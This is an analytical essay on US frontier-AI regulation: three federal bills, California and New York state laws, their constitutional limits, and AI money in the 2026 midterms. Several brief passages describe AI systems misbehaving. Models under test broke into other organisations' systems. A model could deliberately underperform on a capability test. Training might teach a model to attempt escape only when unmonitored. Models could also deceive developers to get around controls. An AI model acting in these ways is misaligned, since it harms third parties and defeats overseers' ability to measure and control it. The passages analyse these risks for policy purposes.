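About five companies would be in the top tier. According to a statement from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, basing coverage on research spending spares smaller companies needless paperwork. The tiers also avoid the EU's problem of imposing the heaviest duties on any company that crosses a compute threshold. But the lowest tier still depends on training compute, which has become a less reliable guide to a model's abilities.

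Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The order can cover development and internal use as well as release. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and renewing it requires a new finding. The developer gets a quick hearing, where the government must prove its case, and the Secretary must lift the order once the danger has passed.

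No other official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of catastrophic risk. If this had been law in June, the Commerce Department would have needed a written finding to suspend Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic could have contested it at a hearing. Officials might still have tried to use export controls on other grounds.

The bill sets a penalty of up to $10 million for each day of violation, which may be less than a company would lose by obeying. Fable 5's 19-day suspension cost Anthropic perhaps $275 million in sales, or about $14 million a day. If most customers had switched to an older Anthropic model, the loss would have been closer to $7 million a day, and obeying would have been cheaper than paying the maximum fine. The bill also treats wilful violations as crimes, which is a stronger deterrent than the fine.

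The office that would run this system looks much weaker than its powers suggest. The July bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but provides no money for the post. The Under Secretary receives incident reports but, unlike the European Commission, can't demand documents or compel anyone to answer questions. Verifiers must refer an imminent danger to the government within 72 hours, but only developers in the top tier have verifiers. The office could receive a smaller company's report and not act on it.

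A shutdown order is also useless if the developer can't carry it out. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as FRONTIER. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026). The July FRONTIER bill reserves this power for the Department of Commerce, so Congress would have to choose one department if it wanted to pass both bills. No developer could keep the required ability for a model whose weights it had already published.

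### One model under three laws

Suppose an American company with $20 billion in revenue finishes training a model called Heron on March 1. It wants its staff to start using Heron the next day and to release it to the public on April 15. On March 20, testers discover that Heron can break into well-defended networks. Suppose also that an approval decision takes 30 days from the test results and a government test before internal use takes ten days. The company, the dates and both waiting times are invented.

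Under FRONTIER, with the July bill's procedure, staff start work with Heron on March 2. If the verifier judges the danger imminent, it must tell the government by March 23. The Secretary can suspend Heron that day. If a final order follows the provisional one, the suspension can last until August 5 without a new finding. If the Secretary does nothing, Heron goes on sale on April 15.

Under MONITOR, the decision comes on April 19, four days after the planned release. If the officials refuse, the company has to improve its safeguards and apply again. If they take 90 days to decide, Heron's release is delayed until June 18 even if they approve it. Requiring approval for release wouldn't by itself stop the staff from using the model in the meantime.

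Under SAFE, government evaluators would test Heron before the company's staff could use it, so they could discover its hacking ability by March 12 instead of March 20. They might then let the company use the model only on computers cut off from the internet. The ten-day delay would also slow the company's research. If Heron makes researchers 20 percent faster than the previous model did, the company would lose about two days' worth of research. That is a small loss compared with the benefit of knowing what the model can do before connecting it to the company's network.

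If Heron is harmless, FRONTIER doesn't delay it, but MONITOR still holds it until April 19 and SAFE still takes ten days. An approval regime therefore imposes most of its delay on harmless models. The four-day delay in this example is trivial, especially if rivals face it too, but with a 90-day decision, the developer of a harmless model would lose two months of sales.

The hardest case is a model with ambiguous results, like those Anthropic got from its biology tests. Under FRONTIER, the government has to prove the danger, so such a model goes on sale. Under MONITOR, it can stay off the market until officials are satisfied. FRONTIER's default makes more sense if dangerous models are rare and tests are unreliable, and MONITOR's makes more sense if a single release could do irreparable harm. SAFE's default depends on the standards. A standard such as "no more than this much help with an attack"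 would let an ambiguous model through, while one that required proof of safety would stop nearly every model.

### Eighteen months and a limit on growth

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills but say that timing is its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the trend METR measured held, the length of tasks that models can manage would double five times in those 18 months, from 27 hours to about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work, before the first routine inspection.

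The delay also creates a political risk. If SAFE became law after July 20, 2027, most of its duties would begin under the president who takes office in January 2029. A new administration that disliked the law could weaken the standards before any developer had organised its work around them. Starting sooner is hard because the government would have to hire evaluators and write standards for tests that scientists are still inventing. Congress could require the duties that need little preparation, such as incident reports and access for evaluators, within a few months and leave the standards for later.

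SAFE is also the first bill to address the pace of AI research directly. CAISI could require developers to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on what goes into developing a model, such as computing power. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. These powers would cover work that continues inside a company while a rule blocks the release of its model.

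A limit on growth could have a large effect. The length of tasks that models can complete currently grows about tenfold in a year. A rule that halved this pace, so that task length doubled every 7.2 months, would allow only about a threefold increase. After one year, any developer outside the rule would be ahead by a factor of more than three, so a growth limit depends on foreign developers taking part even more than a 30-day review does.

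Compliance with the limit would be hard to measure. METR's figure covers mostly software tasks, and a model could improve slowly on those while improving fast at biology. A developer could also have its model deliberately score badly on the test used to set its limit. Limits on computing power are easier to check, since an inspector can count chips, but a better training method raises capability without more chips. CAISI would probably need both kinds of limit and would have to revise them often. Anthropic has promised a proposal on pacing, which may offer a better approach.

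### Who should do the testing

MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private verifiers, while SAFE relies on government staff. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers. Nobody can yet say when testers have done enough to call a system safe, and the best independent work comes from small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Licensing would guarantee them access and customers, giving investors and researchers a reason to develop better tests. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes the idea, says verifiers should compete with each other and be held accountable for real-world outcomes.

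Competition could also make testing worse. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many bad ones. An AI verifier would have perhaps five possible customers in the top tier, and losing one could ruin it. The July FRONTIER bill would have congressional auditors report each year on whether verifiers were still independent of developers. That might expose a captured verifier, but only after it had cleared some models. A stronger safeguard would be for the government to assign a verifier to each developer and collect the fee itself.

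Government evaluators avoid this conflict of interest but need public money. If SAFE put 12 evaluators in each of five companies, at $500,000 per evaluator per year, they would cost $30 million a year, twice CAISI's budget. The staffing level and cost per evaluator are hypothetical, and the total excludes computing power.

### What the developers propose

OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on June 2, the day Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews. The company proposes that Congress require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the staff to do it. CAISI would examine the model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but it couldn't block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model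 without penalty.

Heron's developer could easily comply with this rule. CAISI would report that Heron can break into well-defended networks, the developer would publish that finding and explain its safeguards, and Heron would go on sale on April 15. Publicity would put little pressure on the company, because most victims of Heron's hacking would not be the company's customers, and a few customers might even see the finding as a reason to buy it.

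OpenAI's proposal has good features that can be overlooked in the argument over blocking. CAISI would get permanent legal status, faster hiring, competitive pay and access to classified computers. Developers would have to hire outside auditors each year and undergo periodic assessments by CAISI-certified organisations. Federal agencies couldn't use any frontier model that had skipped a recognised evaluation, which would give foreign developers some reason to submit to one. In return, OpenAI wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks.

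The Institute for Security and Technology, which had warned that the evaluations would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity, also criticizes OpenAI for assuming that an industry of private assessors will grow from almost nothing. With only about five frontier developers, it argues, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently. The institute also thinks the rest of the plan depends on the threat of liability for severe harm, for which OpenAI offers a single principle and no workable standard. The liability criticism seems right, because a developer faces no clear penalty for ignoring a test if the tester can't stop the release and a court can't tell what the developer owed the victims.

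SAFE goes further by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If courts read the provision as strict liability, a company whose systems a model had attacked wouldn't have to prove that the developer was negligent. Like any liability rule, it would do little about a catastrophe that cost more than the developer could pay.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry standards body. American brokers already fund one, FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for them. Such a body can hire experts at industry salaries without waiting for Congress to fund it. But FINRA has thousands of member firms, so no single firm can dominate it. An AI body would have a handful of large members, each of which would profit if the others' models were delayed. Antitrust law is another difficulty, because competitors who agree to hold back products can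 look like a cartel. A body that did more than publish advice would probably need a statute to protect it and a government agency to supervise it.

Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with its public position. In June it said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set by law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Shakeel Hashim, who favours strict rules, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. The draft was not a final position, but the difference between it and the June statement suggests that a developer's general support for regulation is a poor guide to which bill it will support.

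### Harm before release

A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the July 2026 incidents, in which models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems. Hugging Face, the victim in OpenAI's case, reported the break-in five days before OpenAI gave its account.

A strict rule at release makes such damage more likely if it keeps a model in-house for longer. If, for illustration, a test environment had a 1 percent chance of failing each week, the chance of at least one failure would be about 6 percent over six weeks and 17 percent over eighteen. A company could lower the weekly chance by making the environment safer.

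OpenAI had conceded part of this a month before the incidents. Its blueprint says that evaluations triggered by deployment may not show governments enough about how capabilities develop, so it adds periodic assessments of internal use. But the blueprint would require incident reports about "deployed models" and stolen weights, and under that wording OpenAI might not have had to report its own July incident.

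The incidents changed what campaigners asked for. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined other organisations in a letter urging the Senate to require more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026). The signatories wanted compulsory, independent audits. Of the bills, SAFE comes closest to this request.

Even SAFE's test before internal use might not have prevented the July incidents, because they happened during tests. A government evaluator who gives a model tools and asks it to attack a simulated network runs the same risk as the company's own staff. A law would therefore also need rules for tests, such as keeping the strongest models on computers without internet access and having someone ready to switch them off. Evaluators inside the company could check these precautions far more easily than officials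 who see the model for a month before launch.

Legislators would also have to decide when internal use begins. Training produces many intermediate versions of a model, and researchers try them out constantly. If each trial needed a government test, work would stop. But if the rule applied only once the whole company had access, a small team could run a dangerous model for months. A sensible threshold might depend on what the model is allowed to do. Researchers could question an intermediate version freely, but the company would need a government test before letting it change production code, start training runs or use the internet unsupervised.

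The July FRONTIER bill deals with internal incidents mainly through reporting. Even if nobody is hurt, a developer must report when it loses control of a model, or when a model deceives it to get around controls, except in a test designed to provoke such deception. If the bill had been law, the government might have known about the OpenAI incident within 72 hours. Frequent reports would embarrass a developer into fixing the problem, but the fix could be a bad one. Training a model not to escape might stop the attempts, or it might teach the model to try only when no one is monitoring it. Reports would fall in both cases, so reporting works better if outsiders can also inspect the model.

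### Approval as a restraint on speech

Opponents of approval regimes have a constitutional argument as well as an economic one. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, government orders that forbid speech in advance. If releasing a model counts as speech, MONITOR would require developers to get a licence to speak. FRONTIER would be easier to defend because developers could release models without permission unless the government proved a danger.

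Courts have partly answered the question for ordinary software. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the code did when someone ran it. The case for regulating model weights looks even stronger, because hardly anyone can learn anything by reading them and people publish them so that others can run the model.

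A model's answers are closer to speech. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined early in the case to rule that a chatbot's output was speech. Other judges may disagree, since users have their own right to receive information.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on licensing models and classifying AI research, argues that the First Amendment may protect a model's algorithms or output to some degree but doesn't rule out regulation. This is persuasive for a test of whether a model can break into a network, because the government is objecting to an act. It is less persuasive for biology, because a model that explains how to make a pathogen conveys information. A rule against the explanation depends on its content, so courts would usually apply their strictest test. The rule could still survive, since the government's interest in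 preventing an epidemic is about as strong as such interests get, but officials would have to show that no less restrictive rule would work. A requirement to test models' political answers, like China's, would almost certainly be struck down.

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the nearest precedent for dangerous technical knowledge. A federal judge temporarily barred a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar information. The order supports the view that courts will restrain publication when the danger is grave enough. But the restraint became pointless once the information was available elsewhere, which supports the other side's practical point. A developer could make the same argument about its model as soon as a foreign company published the weights of an equally capable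 one.

If courts did treat a release as speech, the law's procedures would matter as much as its purpose. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films. It held that the censor must go to court promptly and prove its case, and that any restraint before the judge's decision must be brief. The hearing in the July FRONTIER bill follows this pattern by putting the burden of proof on the government, although 45 days is a long time for a provisional order. MONITOR would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it gave officials a short deadline to approve the model or take the developer to court.

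### A fair hearing and the limits of delegation

The Constitution also forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, the chance of a mistake and the government's interest. A suspended developer has a strong claim to a hearing, because it can lose millions of dollars a day and test results are often unclear. But in an emergency, the hearing can come after the suspension. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed a city to seize food it considered rotten and let the owner argue later. That ruling supports suspending a developer within hours, but not keeping the suspension in place for weeks without letting it reply.

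*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concludes that the government should clearly define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. A company that is refused an approval it always needed loses less, legally, than a company whose product is taken off the market. This gives pre-release approval an advantage over recall. The advantage shrinks if the law guarantees approval to any model that meets the standard, because a developer that believes its model meets the standard can then claim a right to release it. But developers need that guarantee to plan ahead.

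The remaining objection is that Congress would hand too much power to officials. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but the Supreme Court has not struck down a law for lacking one since 1935, and it rejected another such challenge in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A ban on "unacceptably dangerous" models would therefore probably survive, particularly if the law named the dangers. SAFE's growth limits raise a related problem, because in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court required clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of great economic importance. SAFE explicitly gives CAISI that permission, but an agency that tried to slow AI research under a vaguer law would probably lose in court.

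Vague wording has carried another risk since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. If Congress defined "frontier model" loosely so that the regulator could keep up with the technology, judges would decide what the term meant. A fixed threshold such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be easier to defend in court but would go out of date sooner. Congress could specify the dangers and the procedure in the law and expressly authorise the regulator to change the threshold.

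Using private testers raises a legal problem, because Congress can't give private parties regulatory power over other companies without government supervision. MONITOR and FRONTIER mostly avoid this problem by leaving the decision to officials. An industry body like the one Hassabis proposes would be more open to legal challenge. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had a chance to review the decision.

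The main weakness of *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* as a reply is that a constitutional law can still be too slow. No court has ruled on a licence for a frontier model. The first developer to challenge one might persuade a single judge to suspend the whole licensing system for a year, long enough for more than three doublings at the current pace. If officials skipped hearings or written reasons to save time, the law would be easier to challenge.

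Congress can't fully protect the regulator from the White House. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the protections that kept presidents from dismissing the heads of independent agencies at will. The July FRONTIER bill wouldn't have given its Under Secretary a fixed term anyway. A president who wanted to favour one developer could replace an official who refused to help, and the other developers would have to rely on the written finding, the hearing and the courts.

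## Political support from California's veto to the 2026 midterms

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, a bill to ban the release of unreasonably risky AI models. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. In November 2026, voters elected Wiener to the US House of Representatives. Politicians who support strict rules are clearly in a stronger position than they were in 2024, but it is less clear that voters elected them because of AI.

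### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. It also covered new versions of those models if retraining them cost more than $10 million. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely.

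Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a weapon capable of causing mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million in damage. It then had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm and send the state a statement of compliance. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* notes that the bill prohibited developers from releasing unreasonably risky models.

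Developers still did not need an official's approval to release a model. The developer assessed its own model, an outside auditor checked its compliance once a year, and the attorney general could sue. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, penalties could reach 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that used $200 million of computing, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

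The bill split the AI field and the Democratic Party. Its supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, as well as Elon Musk, the actors' union and more than 120 Hollywood celebrities. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did the researchers Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, and nine California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. After winning amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Opponents argued that the bill was vaguely worded and would entrench the largest companies, although hardly any small company could spend $100 million on training one model.

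Wiener made major concessions in August 2024 to get the bill passed. He removed a proposed state office for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges for false statements, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, so the Assembly vote was six short.

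Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. He argued that a small model in a hospital or power station could also be dangerous, and that a law aimed only at large models might give the public a false sense of security. He was right that compute is a poor measure of danger. But a year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the threshold can't have been the decisive problem. The later law required much less of developers whose models exceeded it.

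### What came back in the later laws

Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise on a replacement. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called it ironic that the group's recommendations mostly matched the policies he had vetoed, though they did not seriously discuss legal liability. Wiener based SB 53 on the group's recommendations on transparency, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. In his office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), he said the law protected communities while letting the industry thrive.

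Amendments also weakened SB 53 as it moved through the legislature. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists changes that reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, gave developers with less than $500 million in revenue lighter duties, and required developers to report some types of incidents only if they caused harm. The last change matters for safety because a near miss can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt.

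New York's RAISE Act, written by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, followed much the same course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing almost all of the text with California's. She signed the act that December after legislators agreed to drop the prohibition and cut the penalties. The agreed version should take effect on January 1, 2027.

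| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Removed |
| Safety duties before training | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting most serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

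Both legislatures voted for the part that could have stopped a release, and both governors then removed it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 contains what California's political process would accept, which was disclosure without substantive safety mandates. A governor may be a better target for lobbying than a legislature because a company has to persuade only one person.

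New York did keep a requirement that large developers pay for the new state office that oversees them. This could help the law last, because the office won't have to compete with schools and roads for money every year.

California returned to AI audits in 2026, but made them voluntary. On September 9, Newsom signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organisations" that can assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to act, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first AI safety law of its kind in the nation, but also describes its framework as voluntary (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill*).

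An early version of SB 813 gave developers a reason to have their models certified. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim could show otherwise. Legislators removed that presumption. Its removal protects victims if the certifiers turn out to be lenient, but leaves developers with little to gain from an assessment except reputation.

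The two laws may matter most as preparation for wider audit requirements. Two of the three federal bills rely on private verifiers, and few exist so far. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that she saw the laws as a first step towards more mandatory audits. OpenAI called them a step in the right direction and said it would prefer Congress to require independent assessments nationally.

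### The fight over state laws

Companies that dislike state AI rules can seek federal preemption, and their allies in Washington have repeatedly tried to secure it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Republican leaders failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill that autumn, and Trump then pursued preemption through an executive order in December.

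The order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with onerous laws. It couldn't cancel any law, because only Congress or a court can. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. The White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He campaigned against AI money instead and won his primary for the state senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

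The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, proposed a shorter freeze on state laws, of three years instead of ten. If the trend METR measured held for three years, the length of tasks that models can complete would double ten times, or grow about a thousandfold. A forecast that far ahead is unreliable, but even a fraction of that growth would leave states without new powers while AI capabilities changed enormously.

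SB 53 and the RAISE Act use the same thresholds and require similar documents, so a developer can write one safety plan to the stricter standard and send it to both states. Supporters of preemption reasonably object to fifty different sets of state rules, but that objection is weak against these two laws.

The complaint would be much stronger against state approval regimes, because a developer can reuse a disclosure document across states but would need a separate approval from each. If five states each had an independent one in ten chance of holding up a given model, the chance that at least one would hold it up is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41 percent. Congress would therefore have a better case for overriding state laws if it created a strict federal rule than if it only required disclosure.

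The three bills of late 2026 nevertheless leave stronger state laws in place, most likely because supporters of federal rules had expected to offer preemption as a concession to industry and Republicans, and had less need to do so after the midterms. Overriding state laws immediately would also leave a gap, since FRONTIER sets no federal standard to replace them and most of SAFE takes effect late. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election even if Congress adds a national standard.

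Leaving state laws alone has a political price. Developers who gain no relief from them have less reason to defend the federal law later.

### Money in the midterms

The 2026 elections were the first in which both sides of the AI debate spent heavily. They mostly used super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

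Groups that favour stronger AI rules outspent the industry side. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, including $44.4 million from groups that favour stronger rules. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports a total of $79 million from a different tracker. Anthropic also gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, but stipulated that the money couldn't go towards elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

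More than a quarter of the money went to the congressional primary in New York's 12th District, where Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was a candidate. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The result was a defeat for Public First, but it's hard to call it a defeat for regulation when the winner held similar views and the losing side spent nearly twice as much.

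After that, the super PACs became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its autumn money into safe seats, where a group can back winners without changing any result. It had done the same in the Texas primaries. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* found that the group had spent more than $1.2 million there on two candidates whose races were never close.

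Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, advertised a success rate of about 92 percent, but backing favourites inflated that figure. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

By Gage's count, Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost them all. The largest was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, according to press reports. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Two newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, spent against candidates they considered too friendly to the industry. Together they reported that all eleven of their targets lost, but both groups counted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so there were ten candidates.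 Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

Party explains these results better than AI does. Gage names nine general-election candidates whom Public First backed and four whom Leading the Future backed.

| Backer | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |

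Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 12 of the 13 candidates, compared with only 8 for predicting that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose. In Florida's 25th District, where the two networks backed opposing candidates, the Democrat with industry support beat the Republican whom the safety group preferred. Thirteen candidates are a small sample, and the networks chose them for their own reasons, but these results show no sign that a candidate's position on AI could outweigh party affiliation.

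### Did AI decide votes?

In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters could name several factors, and *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more people named others, such as corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The figure is still surprisingly high, since Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) observed in August that AI was not a top issue for most voters, apart from the effect of data centres on electricity bills.

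The question also combined AI with data centres, which are noisy and use a lot of power. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, a much clearer result than any of the congressional ones. But a vote against a local data centre doesn't show whether the voter wants the government to test AI models before release.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* instead attributed the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. The two views are compatible if AI added to a general discontent that was already helping Democrats.

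The election may have changed Congress more by making legislators less afraid of AI super PACs. White argues that crypto super PACs got much of their power from their reputation for ending careers, and the same is probably true of AI money. A legislator who saw Leading the Future lose its biggest bet has less reason to fear it, whatever the cause of the loss. Even Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future's network still has just over $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

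### What people say about testing before release

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, half said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. They may have been thinking of jobs, schoolwork or fake videos, so their answers are weak evidence of support for pre-release regulation.

Monmouth University asked a more relevant question in January 2023, when it polled 805 adults on whether they favoured a federal agency to regulate AI "similar to how the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices". Fifty-five percent did, but Monmouth did not mention years of waiting or higher costs in the question.

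The wording of a poll can reverse its result. In 2024, a poll commissioned by the Center for AI Safety, one of SB 1047's sponsors, found that 77 percent of Californians supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, ran its own poll and told respondents that small startups could face tens of millions of dollars in fines and that companies might leave the state. In that poll, 28 percent supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it. The chamber's description was misleading, given the bill's $100 million threshold, but opponents of a strict rule would make the same claims in a real campaign.

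Support stays higher when a question mentions delay only in general terms. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness. *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) reports that 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while only 9 percent preferred speed with fewer rules. But "more slowly" is vague, and respondents might answer differently if it meant waiting an extra month for a better medical tool.

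Support for regulation falls when China is mentioned, but it doesn't disappear. In summer 2024, YouGov polled about 1,000 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to rushing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. In a second question, which named China, 50 percent wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and strict testing, 23 percent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China, and about a quarter chose neither.

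None of these questions was about a particular rule, such as a 30-day government test that could block a release. The answers suggest that a politician could vote for such a rule without offending most voters, but they don't show that many voters would punish a politician who later weakened it.

### Could a strict rule last?

The costs of a strict rule fall on a few companies, while its benefits are spread across the whole population. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that laws of this kind are hard to pass and easy for the regulated companies to erode afterwards. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a rule reduced the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point, which would be worth $1 billion a year, or about $3 for each American. If it cost five developers $500 million between them, each would lose $100 million.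 The rule would be well worth having, but the developers would hire lobbyists to fight it, and few people would write to Congress for a $3 benefit.

AI is unusual in that supporters of regulation also have rich backers. Their money makes up for much of the public's inattention, but a good deal of it comes from Anthropic and people who work in the industry. Hashim found Anthropic's draft bill weak, so advocates of an approval regime can't count on the company to fund every step towards one.

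Attention is a less reliable political resource than money. Washington acted in 2026 after Mythos and again after models broke into other organisations' systems, much as Congress strengthened drug law after poisonings. Such support may fade between incidents. If it halved every six months, only an eighth would remain when most of the SAFE AI Act's duties began. A successful rule makes this worse, because customers notice the models it delays but nobody notices the attacks it prevents. But models are improving so quickly that new incidents may keep attention on the subject.

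On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everybody voted, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law early in 2027 that makes testing and approval mandatory for the most powerful models, and thinks Trump might sign it because he hates losing. That seems optimistic for approval, given that Trump removed a 90-day wait even from a voluntary order.

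A signed law would be much harder to remove than an executive order, since repeal would face the same filibuster. But a hostile president could still weaken it by appointing officials who approve everything, and Congress could cut the testers' funding. Industry fees would help protect the testers from budget cuts, as they do at the FDA and will at New York's new office.

Both parties have an economic reason to hesitate. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of American output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. The true contribution was smaller, because much of the equipment was imported. Even so, a president who feared a recession would listen to a company that threatened to invest less.

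A short release review threatens this investment much less than the campaign against data centres does, because a developer can keep building during a 30-day test but not during a construction ban. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in American data-centre capacity. The danger for supporters of release rules is that politicians may satisfy anxious voters by restricting data centres, which are visible and unpopular, instead of regulating the models.

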